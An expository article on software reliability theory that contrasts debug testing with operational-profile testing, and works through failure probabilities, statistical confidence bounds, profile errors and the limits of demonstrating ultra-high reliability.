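# Debug testing and operational-profile testing in software reliability theory

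## Two purposes of testing and the terms needed to compare them

Software testing means running a program on selected inputs and checking what it does. Engineers select those inputs in two ways. In debug testing, they choose inputs that they think are likely to make the program fail, or that exercise untested parts of it, so that they can fix whatever goes wrong. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random with the same probabilities as in actual use, so the share of runs that fail estimates how often users will encounter a failure. The comparison belongs to software reliability theory, the part of software engineering in which researchers treat failures as random events and try to estimate their probability.

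Much of that comparison goes back to Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), who distinguish two goals of testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. One is to achieve adequate quality by probing the software for defects and removing them, and the other is to assess the quality the software already has. Debug testing mainly serves the first goal and operational testing the second, though they concede that the names are arbitrary and that most techniques do a little of both. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, had already given system testing two functions, validating software and improving it, and had associated reliability measurement mostly with validation.

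Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares debug testing to driving practice and operational-profile testing to the driving examination. An instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres because the pupil gets them wrong, while an examiner wants to know how the pupil drives. The share of manoeuvres the pupil gets wrong in a lesson devoted to difficult ones is not a sensible forecast of their daily driving. Zhao notes that the analogy covers only the purpose of testing, since an examination route is not a statistical sample of everyday roads.

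Operational testing is also called "statistical testing", "acceptance testing" and, in Testing Standards' *Reliability Guidelines*, "reliability testing". Another name, "random testing", is the most misleading, because many writers use it to mean testing in which every possible input is equally likely to be chosen, and hardly anyone uses software that way.

### Demands, failures and oracles

A demand is one complete use of the system, counted as one test or one operation. In the model that Frankl and colleagues use, the program takes a single input, computes a single result and stops, and nothing it did earlier affects the result. Many real programs don't work this way, but a tester can still treat a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a standard reset state, as one somewhat artificial input.

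*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, applies the idea to control software. If a program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, one demand is a list of 200 numbers. This definition is clumsy but hard to avoid, because successive sensor readings in an aircraft depend heavily on one another and so cannot count as separate trials. Zhao notes that for a language model, a demand might be one prompt with its response, or a whole billing dispute that runs over several turns. The choice changes the failure rate per demand. If a model fails on one response in 1,000, independently each time, about one in 100 ten-response conversations will contain a failure.

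A failure is behaviour on one demand that violates the specification. Frankl and colleagues treat the specification as a set of permitted input-output pairs, so the program fails on an input when it produces an output not permitted for that input. If the specification does not cover an input, the program cannot fail on it. A vague specification therefore makes it unclear what counts as a failure. The definition deliberately ignores damage, so a misprinted date and a lost payment each count as one failure. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying the results separately to classes of failure with different severity. Littlewood and Strigini treat safety this way, as reliability with respect to dangerous failures only.

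The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is a failure. It may be a specification that a machine can check, a person, or another program. Real oracles sometimes reject correct outputs and pass wrong ones, but the 1998 models assume a perfect oracle. This assumption does little harm for a program that computes sines, but it is much harder to justify when the output is prose, partly because, as Zhao notes, human raters disagree and language models acting as judges have biases, including one towards their own output.

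### Why the theory avoids the word "fault"

People usually say that a program contains a number of bugs, or faults, and that testing reduces that number. The IEEE standard glossary defines a fault as the part of a source program that causes a failure. Frankl and colleagues object that there is generally no unique part of this kind. In practice, a program fails, a programmer changes it, and the failure goes away. People then describe "the fault" by describing the change, but infinitely many other changes would have fixed the same failures. A mistyped variable looks like an exception, because everyone would repair it the same way. But when the programmer forgot to handle some case, reasonable people disagree about the repair, and no existing line of code caused the failure.

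Experiment may not identify a program's faults uniquely. Suppose a debugging team tests and repairs the program until no more failures appear, and we read the faults off its list of changes, leaving out any that the team introduced itself. Another team, or the same team on another occasion, might produce a different list. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, on the usual count, a tester who needs several partial repairs to fix what a colleague fixes with one has found more faults.

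A failure region is the set of failing inputs that one fix removes. The fix must be conservative, meaning that the program no longer fails on those inputs and does not start failing on any input where it succeeded before. If one change fixes one set of failing inputs and another change fixes a second set, some third change will always fix both at once, so the question of whether the program had one bug or two has no definite answer. The set of inputs that no longer fail is still definite, and reliability depends only on how probable those inputs are in use.

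The argument seems right, though Frankl and colleagues partly abandon it in their models. To calculate anything, they assume that every tester who sees a given failure makes the same successful fix, and that failure regions do not overlap. Under those assumptions, the regions are fixed properties of the program, much as faults were supposed to be. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, especially for highly reliable programs, whose remaining failures may depend on rare and complicated combinations of circumstances. The way a tester found a failure may also suggest a good repair or a bad one. The change of vocabulary does make these assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them.

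### The operational profile and the failure probability

The operational profile Q gives each possible input t a probability Q(t), the chance that a demand in actual use will be that input. The probabilities sum to 1. Write φ(t) = 1 if the program fails on t and φ(t) = 0 if it succeeds. The failure probability θ, the chance that one demand drawn from the profile fails, is

θ = Σ Q(t)φ(t), which is simply the sum of Q(t) over the failing inputs.

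The reliability over N demands is the chance of getting through all of them without a failure:

R(N) = (1 − θ)^N.

This supposes that the demands are independent draws from Q and that nobody changes the program in the meantime.

Take a program that receives three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Share of that kind that fails | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | none | 0 |
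| B | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000099 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 0.0005 |

The contributions add up to θ = 0.000599, or about one failure in 1,670 demands. R(1,000) is therefore about 0.55, which is the probability that a user who makes 1,000 requests sees no failure. A tester who draws only from C sees half of all tests fail, which is more than 800 times θ. This 50% is the correct failure rate for requests of kind C, but it would be a mistake to read it as the failure rate in use.

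If another customer's requests to the same program are 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, the failure probability rises to 0.0504, about one demand in 20, even though the code is unchanged. This also happens in practice. According to Littlewood and Strigini, operating systems have dramatically different profiles from one user to another, so their users see very different reliabilities. A program's reliability must therefore be stated for a specific profile.

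Musa, then at AT&T Bell Labs, set out a systematic procedure for developing an operational profile in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). He described the profile as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used, and he wanted developers to use it to divide both their effort and their tests among functions. His later teaching slides, *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), apply the procedure to Fone Follower, a call-forwarding product. The first step is to identify what initiates operations: users, whose types are derived from the types of customer; external systems, here the telephone network; and the system itself. The finished profile lists every operation with its probability. For example, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.18 to a voice call that the subscriber answers and for which there is no pager.

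The numbers come from field data where there are any. Otherwise, developers can usually make reasonable estimates, according to StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, which uses the same product as its example. It also holds that a profile with errors is far better than none. Littlewood and Strigini report Musa's figures for the effort required, which range from one person-week to one person-year, with an average of about two person-months for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and a duration of 18 months.

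The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes another way to build a profile, for software that people use in sequences of steps. The analyst identifies the states a user can be in, the possible moves between them, and the probability of each move. The resulting usage model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next move depends only on the present state. A random walk through the chain produces one scenario of use.

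Both methods work with operations or states, which are far coarser than the individual inputs over which the theory defines Q. A rough profile may be good enough to tell testers where to spend their time, but it is less adequate for estimating θ. Littlewood and Strigini warn that errors in the profile can in theory put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. They report that some authors expect the likely errors to do little damage, but testers had too little experience to know beforehand which approximations were safe. In the program above, an error of less than one percentage point in the profile can make the estimate wrong by a factor of eight. If C really makes up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, with the difference taken from A, θ is about 0.0051.

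### How debug testers choose their inputs

A debug tester has a profile too, even if nobody writes it down. The test profile V gives the probability with which the tester selects each input. Operational testers set V equal to Q, while debug testers base V on their beliefs about where the failing inputs lie. Frankl and colleagues remark that an ideal debug strategy would give probability zero to every input on which the program succeeds.

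Debug testing takes several common forms. In coverage testing, the tester selects inputs until they have exercised every part of the program or its specification at least once, such as every statement in the code or every function the program should perform. Boundary testing concentrates on inputs at or near the limits of the permitted ranges. Stress testing puts the program under extreme conditions, such as very heavy load. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI model behave harmfully. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that an oracle judges to have produced the harmful behaviour.

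Each failure region has two probabilities. Its failure rate q is the chance that one operational demand falls in the region, and its detection rate d is the chance that one debug test does. Suppose a single fix would cure all the failing requests of kind C in the example. That region has q = 0.0005, and d = 0.5 for the tester who draws only from C. This tester will never find the failing requests of kind B, which have a combined probability of 0.000099 in use.

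### Measuring reliability and improving it

Two questions now need keeping apart: which kind of testing measures reliability, and which improves it more?

Operational testing is the right choice for measurement. When V differs from Q, the chance that a test hits a failure region need not be related to the chance that a user does. The proportion of failures among debug tests therefore doesn't estimate θ unless the tester knows how V differs from Q and corrects for it.

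Improvement is judged by delivered reliability, the reliability in use of the software after engineers have fixed the failures that testing exposed. The argument about measurement does not settle which kind of testing improves it more. A tester who draws only from C needs two tests on average to hit the failing region there, while an operational tester needs 2,000. Fixing that region lowers θ to 0.000099 and raises R(1,000) to about 0.91. The debug tester therefore gets most of the available improvement for almost no work, even though the failure rate in those tests is worthless as an estimate of θ. But if the tester instead followed a hunch about a fourth kind of request, which always fails and which users send once in ten million demands, the first test would expose the failure and even a perfect fix would make no noticeable difference to users.

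People mistake an answer to either question for an answer to the other. Because only operational testing yields a direct estimate of reliability, some conclude that it is the better way to test overall. Cleanroom, a development method that generally omits debug testing, is about as extreme an example of this view as possible. Working testers more often infer the quality of the software they deliver from the number of failures they find. Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of software such as flight control are profoundly disturbed by the suggestion that they give up debug testing, but add that the general confidence in debug testing also lacks real proof.

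The testing needed to improve reliability differs most from the testing needed to demonstrate it when software hardly ever fails. An operational test then has almost no chance of hitting a failing input, so debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement. Demonstrating any improvement, however, would take more operational testing than anyone could carry out.

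## Statistical theory: what each kind of test says about the chance of failure

If k out of n operational tests fail, the natural estimate of θ is k/n. Provided that the demands are independent and each fails with the same probability θ, the count follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n demands) = C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k demands out of n. The same distribution yields an interval for θ. The usual 95% interval leaves out any value of θ under which a count as high as the one observed, or as low, would have had a probability below 2.5%.

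The program in the previous section, with θ = 0.000599, would fail about six times in 10,000 operational tests. A tester who saw six failures would estimate θ at 0.0006, with a 95% interval from about 0.00022 to 0.0013. The top of that range is about six times the bottom, so 10,000 tests give a fairly rough estimate when failures are this rare.

### When no test fails

Buyers of critical software usually want to see no failures at all. The chance of n clean demands in a row is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound on θ is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

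θ(upper) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. So 300 clean tests put θ below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. Showing that θ is below 0.001 takes exactly 2,995 clean tests at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe how a utility company volunteered to show a regulator that the software-based protection system of a nuclear reactor failed on at most one demand in 1,000. A demand was a set of sensor readings that required the reactor to shut down safely. The company owned a simulator that could produce statistically realistic demands, and the system had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure. The target was fairly modest because other defences backed up the software, including a simple shutdown system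 that used no software.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, that applies the same arithmetic to stricter targets. In the standard's strictest class, a system that acts on demand must have a probability of failure per demand between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The table requires 300,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 460,000 for 99%.

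Good software often fails such a test. A program with θ = 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure. Even a program with θ = 0.0001 fails the test 37% of the time. Littlewood and Wright point out that one failure in 6,636 demands supports the same 99% bound, so a failure-free run is not statistically necessary. The requirement comes from safety policy, because a regulator will not license a system with a known defect, whatever its measured failure rate.

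The 99% is a property of the test procedure. If θ were 0.001 or more, the chance of 4,603 demands without a failure would be at most 1%. The probability that θ is below 0.001 need not be 99%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis does give the probability that θ is below 0.001, but the tester has to state a prior belief about θ. Littlewood and Wright use the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. After k failures in n demands, the updated belief has a density proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k), which is a Beta distribution. The average of θ under this distribution is the probability that the next demand fails:

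P(next demand fails) = (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests.

After n clean tests, the probability that θ is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1). For p = 0.001, this probability reaches 99% after 4,602 clean tests, one fewer than in the classical calculation.

This close agreement is partly due to the choice of prior. The uniform prior, though it looks neutral, assigns a 50% probability to the program failing on more than half of all demands, which hardly anyone believes about software that has reached acceptance testing. A tester with good grounds for optimism could reach the same conclusion with fewer tests, but justifying that optimism is difficult, and much more so when the target is very strict.

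The Bayesian calculation also gives the chance that the next m demands all succeed after n clean tests, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For a system that has just passed 4,602 demands, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 0.82. The operator can therefore be 99% sure that θ is below 0.001 and still face an 18% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Wright prefer requirements that specify the chance of surviving a given number of demands, because a bound on θ does not limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases.

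### Why debug results do not fix θ

A debug tester can also divide failures by tests. The result is a perfectly good estimate of a different quantity,

δ = Σ V(t)φ(t), the sum of V(t) over the failing inputs.

This is the chance that one debug test fails, which need bear no relation to θ, as Frankl and colleagues note.

Suppose two programs each receive the three kinds of request in the same proportions as in the previous section. A debug tester who suspects that C requests cause failures uses 90% of the tests on them, and within each kind chooses requests with the same relative frequencies as users do.

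| Kind of request | Share of use | Share of debug tests | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | always fails | never fails |
| B | 9.9% | 9% | never fails | never fails |
| C | 0.1% | 90% | never fails | fails 1 time in 90 |
| Failure rate in debug tests (δ) | | | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Failure probability in use (θ) | | | 0.9 | 0.000011 |

Both programs fail on 1% of debug tests, but in use Program 1 fails on 90% of demands and Program 2 on about one in 90,000. A tester who reports 1% as the failure probability therefore understates it by a factor of 90 for Program 1 and overstates it by a factor of 900 for Program 2. The possible error depends on the ratio Q(t)/V(t), which here ranges from 1/900 for C to 90 for A. The true θ can therefore lie anywhere from δ/900 to 90δ, and counting failures does not narrow that range.

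A tester who kept records would notice that Program 1's failures all came from A, and could reweight the results if both profiles were known. But reweighting cannot help with inputs the tester never selects. Suppose all the tests come from C. One program fails on half of the C requests and on nothing else, so θ = 0.0005. Another fails on the same C requests and on every A request, so θ = 0.9005. The two programs would produce identical test records, so no analysis of those records could tell them apart.

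A debug failure rate can be lower than the failure rate in ordinary use, even though debug tests are deliberately difficult. Program 1 is an example, and there is a general reason to expect others. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, so an engineer can learn about ordinary loads from extreme ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. Its failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no scale of stress on which everyday use ranks below the test. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, consider a reliably pessimistic profile even harder to choose than a realistic one.

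A debug campaign that finds no failures has the same limitation. If 3,000 debug tests all pass, δ is below about 0.001, but θ could still have any value. The same is true of a red team that reports no findings.

### What the operational estimate takes for granted

The operational estimate holds only if the demands are independent draws from the right profile, the program stays the same throughout, and the oracle gives correct verdicts. Daniels and Tudor argue that software seldom meets these conditions and that the resulting failure rates are too optimistic.

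One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The first 65,535 runs succeed, but on the next the counter wraps round to zero and the program fails. A tester who applied the 3/n rule after those successful runs would put θ below 0.00005, even though the next run was certain to fail.

The example is a good reason not to count runs as independent demands when the program carries state from one run to the next, but it is a weaker objection to the theory itself. If one demand covers everything between two resets, the counter overflows within that demand and the test exposes the failure. Testing then takes much longer, because if the real system runs for months between resets, each test must also cover months of operation. Daniels and Tudor similarly point out that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence that any copy will survive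 a second hour. The reactor system was an easier case, because its demands would be far apart and a restart after each shutdown would plausibly clear any state left from the previous demand.

Their leap-year example is more troublesome. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016 and works for 35,040 hours before it fails on 29 February 2020. If a tester had instead drawn dates at random from the four-year cycle, about one demand in 1,461 would have fallen on the bad day. If the program fails on every demand that day, θ is about 0.0007, so a claim that θ is below 0.001 would be true. But it would be of little comfort, because all the failures would occur on the same day and affect every user at once. The formula R(N) = (1 − θ)^N fails here because real demands come in date order and are not independent draws.

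An oracle can miss failures or raise false alarms, and both errors distort the estimate of θ. If it catches only a fraction c of failures, the tests estimate cθ, and n tests with no reported failures show only that θ is below about 3/(cn). An oracle that misses half the failures therefore doubles the bound. False alarms do more harm when the program is reliable. If the oracle wrongly rejects one correct output in 1,000, a perfect program will appear to have θ = 0.001, and somebody will have to examine every reported failure by hand. Bertolino and Strigini consider a perfect oracle a reasonable assumption when a person examines the results of a few tests. Thousands or millions of tests need an automatic oracle, which can usually check only some of the conditions a correct output must satisfy.

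### Errors in the profile

The effect of a wrong profile has an exact limit. Suppose the tests come from a profile Q′ while users follow Q, and let θ′ be the failure probability under Q′. Then

θ − θ′ = Σ (Q(t) − Q′(t))φ(t).

Since φ merely picks out a set of inputs, the difference cannot be larger than the greatest disagreement between the two profiles about the probability of any set. This quantity is the total variation distance,

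D = ½ Σ |Q(t) − Q′(t)|,

and so θ ≤ θ′ + D. If testing has shown that θ′ is at most 0.001 and D is 0.02, the tester can claim only that θ is at most 0.021. Further testing hardly helps. Even an endless run of clean tests, which would bring θ′ down to zero, would leave the limit at 0.02.

The bound is a worst case, reached when the program fails on exactly those inputs whose frequency the tester underestimated. The change in θ is usually smaller. When the share of C requests rose from 0.1% to 1% in the previous section's example, the distance was 0.009 and θ rose by 0.0045, half the maximum, because only half of the C requests fail. But a tester who doesn't know which inputs fail cannot rule out the worst case without another argument. To guarantee θ below 0.001 from the bound alone, the profile must be accurate to within less than 0.1% of total use.

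D, the distance between the test and field input profiles, is hard to assess because practical profiles give probabilities for whole operations, not individual inputs. Comparing the operation probabilities with field data gives a distance that is never larger than D and may be much smaller. A test profile could match the frequency of every operation and still choose unrealistic inputs within each one.

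Debug testing is an extreme case of the same formula. In the table above, the distance between the debug profile and the operational profile is 0.899. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on θ of about 0.91, which holds for Program 1 but is too high to be useful to its owner.

### What a fix does to earlier evidence

Estimating θ for the program just tested is relatively straightforward. But if a test fails and a programmer fixes the program, the tester's evidence is about the version before the fix. The fix probably improved the program, but it may have had no effect or introduced a new failure region. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do.

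Reliability-growth models estimate a program's current reliability and predict how it will change by extrapolating the trend in the time between successive failures, each followed by a fix. No single model is accurate for every program, so analysts fit several and check which has best predicted the later failures of the program they are studying. The failure data must come from operational use or from tests that represent it. Most models assume that fixes are perfect, or average out the effect of an occasional bad fix.

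Littlewood and Strigini apply one such model to failures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the software had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. After 130 failures, the figures were 74,364 and 1,054. Testing for nearly twelve times as long had increased the estimate less than fourfold. Testing tends to find failure regions with high failure rates early, so the remaining regions are smaller and take longer to find and fix.

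For safety-critical systems, the usual proposal is to ignore the earlier evidence and repeat the original test on the repaired program. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. Ignoring the program's previous successes is conservative, but the proposal also ignores the failure. A failure on the tenth demand suggests that the developers are less capable and the problem harder than expected, and one successful repair doesn't cancel that evidence. A tester who repeats the same test often enough will also eventually pass any program that sometimes works. If θ = 0.002 and the fixes achieve nothing, a program completes 4,603 demands without failure about once in 10,000 attempts.

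Their alternative starts from the uniform prior and keeps the failure in the record. To be 99% sure that θ is below 0.001, the tester needs the following totals.

| Failed demands so far | Total demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,200, the repaired program must complete 5,435 further demands without a failure. If it fails again after 2,500 of these, the next version must complete 4,702. The test after the first failure is 6,634 demands long if that failure comes on the first demand, and 2,033 if it comes on the last demand of the original test. By this standard, restarting the original test is too lenient if the failure comes before demand 2,033 and stricter than necessary if it comes later.

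The answer changes if the requirement is a forecast, such as a 90% chance that the system survives its next 1,000 demands. Under the same prior, this takes 8,999 demands with no failures, or about 18,500 in total with one failure. The test that follows a failure is then always longer than the original, even when the failure came on the original's last demand. That seems closer to what a cautious regulator would want, and it is a good reason to state the requirement as a forecast.

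The rule counts the old failure against the new version, so it allows for a fix that achieved nothing. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that it does not allow for a fix that made the program worse. Nobody has a satisfactory model of that possibility, and Bertolino and Strigini describe starting from scratch after any change as the normal practice for software with very high reliability requirements.

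### Where testing time runs out

Civil aviation requires that critical systems cause fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini defend this absurd-sounding number as a requirement. At that rate, a single system has a probability of about 0.1 of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

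It is hard to show that a system meets a very strict reliability requirement. Under a Bayesian calculation with no prior knowledge, a continuously operating system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. Demonstrating a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. A stronger prior belief could shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on that belief. For example, someone who needs a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

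Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same limit by classical methods. They consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a satisfactory estimate.

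They also ask whether reliability-growth models can get around the limit. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms implies that each further fix cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs per second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which would take 23 fixes to reach. Waiting for the 23rd failure region to appear would alone take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These calculations favour the models, because they assume that a trend fitted to a handful of fixes continues unchanged across many orders of magnitude.

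Systems that receive inputs rarely but can process a test quickly are an exception. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days for the same target. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because slower systems tend to need more time for each input. The reactor's protection system had a similar advantage, because a simulator could produce thousands of demands that rarely occur in a real plant.

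Cheap computing weakens part of the argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies, because complete fault-tolerant systems are expensive. A million copies of the software alone, running in simulation, would accumulate 4.6 billion hours in a little over six months, the total IEC 61508 requires to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence. The bound on profile error would then become the obstacle, because the simulated conditions would have to match real ones to within about one part in a billion. An oracle would also have to recognise a failure that occurs once in a billion hours. It is hard to see how anyone could show that either requirement had been met.

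### Evidence other than clean operational tests

Operational testing is still useful for critical software, even though it cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Many systems can tolerate one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands, often because they have other defences behind them, and testing can demonstrate those levels. It can also refute claims that it could never confirm. For example, a single failure in the first 5,000 hours is strong evidence against a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours. But claims of reliability far beyond what the amount of testing can support must rest mainly on other evidence.

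One kind of evidence that Littlewood and Strigini examine is the developers' record. Suppose the same method has produced n earlier systems, all of which achieved the required reliability. With no other knowledge, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still about an 8% chance that the next system will fall short, even on the doubtful assumption that it resembles the earlier ones. Few development methods have produced ten systems of demonstrated ultra-high reliability.

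Mathematical proof can exclude particular failures, such as two processes waiting for each other forever, and so reduce what testing has to cover. But proofs may contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Developers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program, then decide each output by a vote among the versions. If the versions failed independently, the chance of several failing together would be the product of their separate chances, which would be tiny. Experiments found an improvement, but much less than independence would give, because inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for another. Combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect the gain to be dramatic.

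Testability is a more ambitious idea, because it would let clean debug tests count as evidence about use. In the definition that Bertolino and Strigini propose, it is the probability h that a test detects something wrong, given that the program has any defect at all. Suppose P is the prior probability that the program is perfect. After T clean tests,

P(perfect | T clean tests) = P / [P + (1 − h)^T (1 − P)].

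The tests can follow any profile for which h is known, because a perfect program never fails under any profile. Establishing a high probability of perfection could be very useful. For software that runs 20 times a second for ten years, a 99% probability of perfection means at least a 99% chance of no failure in that time. Reaching the same figure from θ alone would require θ to be well below 10⁻¹¹, assuming independent failures.

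Earlier writers had used the classical figure 1 − (1 − h)^T as their confidence that a program is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini show that this can be very misleading. If 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, and an imperfect program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests, then the 200 perfect programs will pass and so will about 490 of the others. A program that passes therefore has a 29% chance of being perfect, although the classical confidence is 95%.

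It is also not always good for a program's defects to be easy to detect. Suppose the tests follow the operational profile and a perfect oracle judges them. Then h is also the failure probability of any imperfect program. With a prior probability of perfection of 0.1 and 1,000 tests without a failure, the formula gives these results.

| Testability h | Probability that the program is perfect | Expected θ |
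|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.000089 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.00077 |
| 0.01 | 0.9996 | 0.0000039 |

Raising h from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes perfection more likely but makes the expected failure probability almost nine times higher, because the imperfect programs that pass the tests fail more often. Only a much larger increase in h lowers the expected failure probability. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend making defects easier to detect without making failures more frequent in use. Testers can do this by checking the program's internal state as well as its output, or by choosing inputs more likely to expose remaining defects.

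The method's weak point is that h is hard to estimate. The standard way is to plant artificial defects in the program and see how often tests reveal them, but nobody knows whether these resemble the real defects that earlier testing missed. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that testability cannot currently demonstrate ultra-high reliability and may never be able to. The method also requires the tester to believe that the program might be perfect. If the tester is certain that the program fails on some inputs, P is zero and stays at zero however many tests the program passes.

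## Mathematical models of which testing leaves the better program

### Scoring a method by its chance of finding a failure

Early models of testing compared partition testing with random testing by the probability that each would find at least one failure, not by how reliable the program would be after repair. A partition tester divides the inputs into groups called subdomains, such as all the inputs that use one function of the program, and draws some tests from each. A random tester draws the same total number of tests from all the inputs, choosing them either as often as they occur in use or with equal probability.

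Suppose a fraction θᵢ of subdomain i fails, and the partition tester gives it nᵢ of the n tests. The chance of finding at least one failure is then

partition testing: 1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes the set-up as 25 or 50 subdomains with one test in each. Every subdomain had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing had only a small advantage, although this set-up should favour it because a single test almost always exposes a subdomain that fails on nearly all its inputs. Random testing did as well with 32 tests as partition testing did with 25.

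Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the simulation's settings were unrepresentative, so they varied the number of subdomains, the number of tests and the failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. A simpler case suggests the most that partitioning alone can achieve. Suppose K subdomains are used equally often and all the failing inputs lie in one of them. If the program fails on every input in that subdomain, one test in each subdomain is certain to find a failure, while K random tests find one about 63% of the time when K is large. Partition testing did much better only in models where it put extra tests in small subdomains with high failure rates. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that testers gain from knowing where failures are likely, but gain little from making the inputs within each subdomain behave alike.

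In 1991 Weyuker and Jeng compared partition testing with random testing by proof instead of simulation. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports their finding that partition testing can be better or worse, depending on how far the subdomains concentrate the failing inputs. It is never worse if all subdomains have the same size and receive the same number of tests. In 1994 Chen and Yu extended this guarantee to subdomains of any size, provided that each receives tests in proportion to its size. If subdomain i contains a share wᵢ of the inputs, has failure rate θᵢ and receives wᵢn of the n tests, the chance of finding no failure is Π (1 − θᵢ)^(wᵢn). A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so this is at most (1 − θ)^n, the chance that n random tests find no failure when the overall failure rate is θ. Chen and Yu later proved that no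 other allocation guarantees that partition testing is never worse for every program.

The guarantee is modest. Chen and colleagues report that a refined version of proportional sampling improved on random testing by an average of about 7.5% in programs with planted errors. In *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, Ntafos (2001) wrote that the early studies indicated that partition testing is not significantly more effective than random testing.

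All these results count a failure that users meet every day the same as one they will never meet. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately, to measure fault detection without preferring one fault to another. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, objected that such a score reveals little about the program after repair. A method that easily finds small failure regions can score higher than one that sometimes finds a large region, yet leave users with worse software. They accept that the score may suit a tester deciding when to stop, because a run without failures is most reassuring when the method was very likely to find a fault.

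### A model of the program after repair

If a program has a single failure region with failure rate q and detection rate d, all T debug tests miss the region with probability (1 − d)^T, and θ remains q. If any test hits it, the fix reduces θ to zero. The expected θ after debug testing is therefore q(1 − d)^T. An operational test hits the region with probability q, so the expected θ after T operational tests is q(1 − q)^T. Debug testing gives a lower expected θ whenever d is greater than q.

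For a program with several failure regions, Frankl and colleagues add up the contributions:

debug testing: E(θ) = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

operational testing: E(θ) = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T.

Each term is the failure rate of one region multiplied by the chance that the region survives testing. If every region's detection rate is at least as high as its failure rate, debug testing cannot do worse than operational testing. Frankl and colleagues think testers who trust debug testing are probably assuming this, but they call it a very strong assumption. If it is false for even one large region, which method does better depends on the numerical values.

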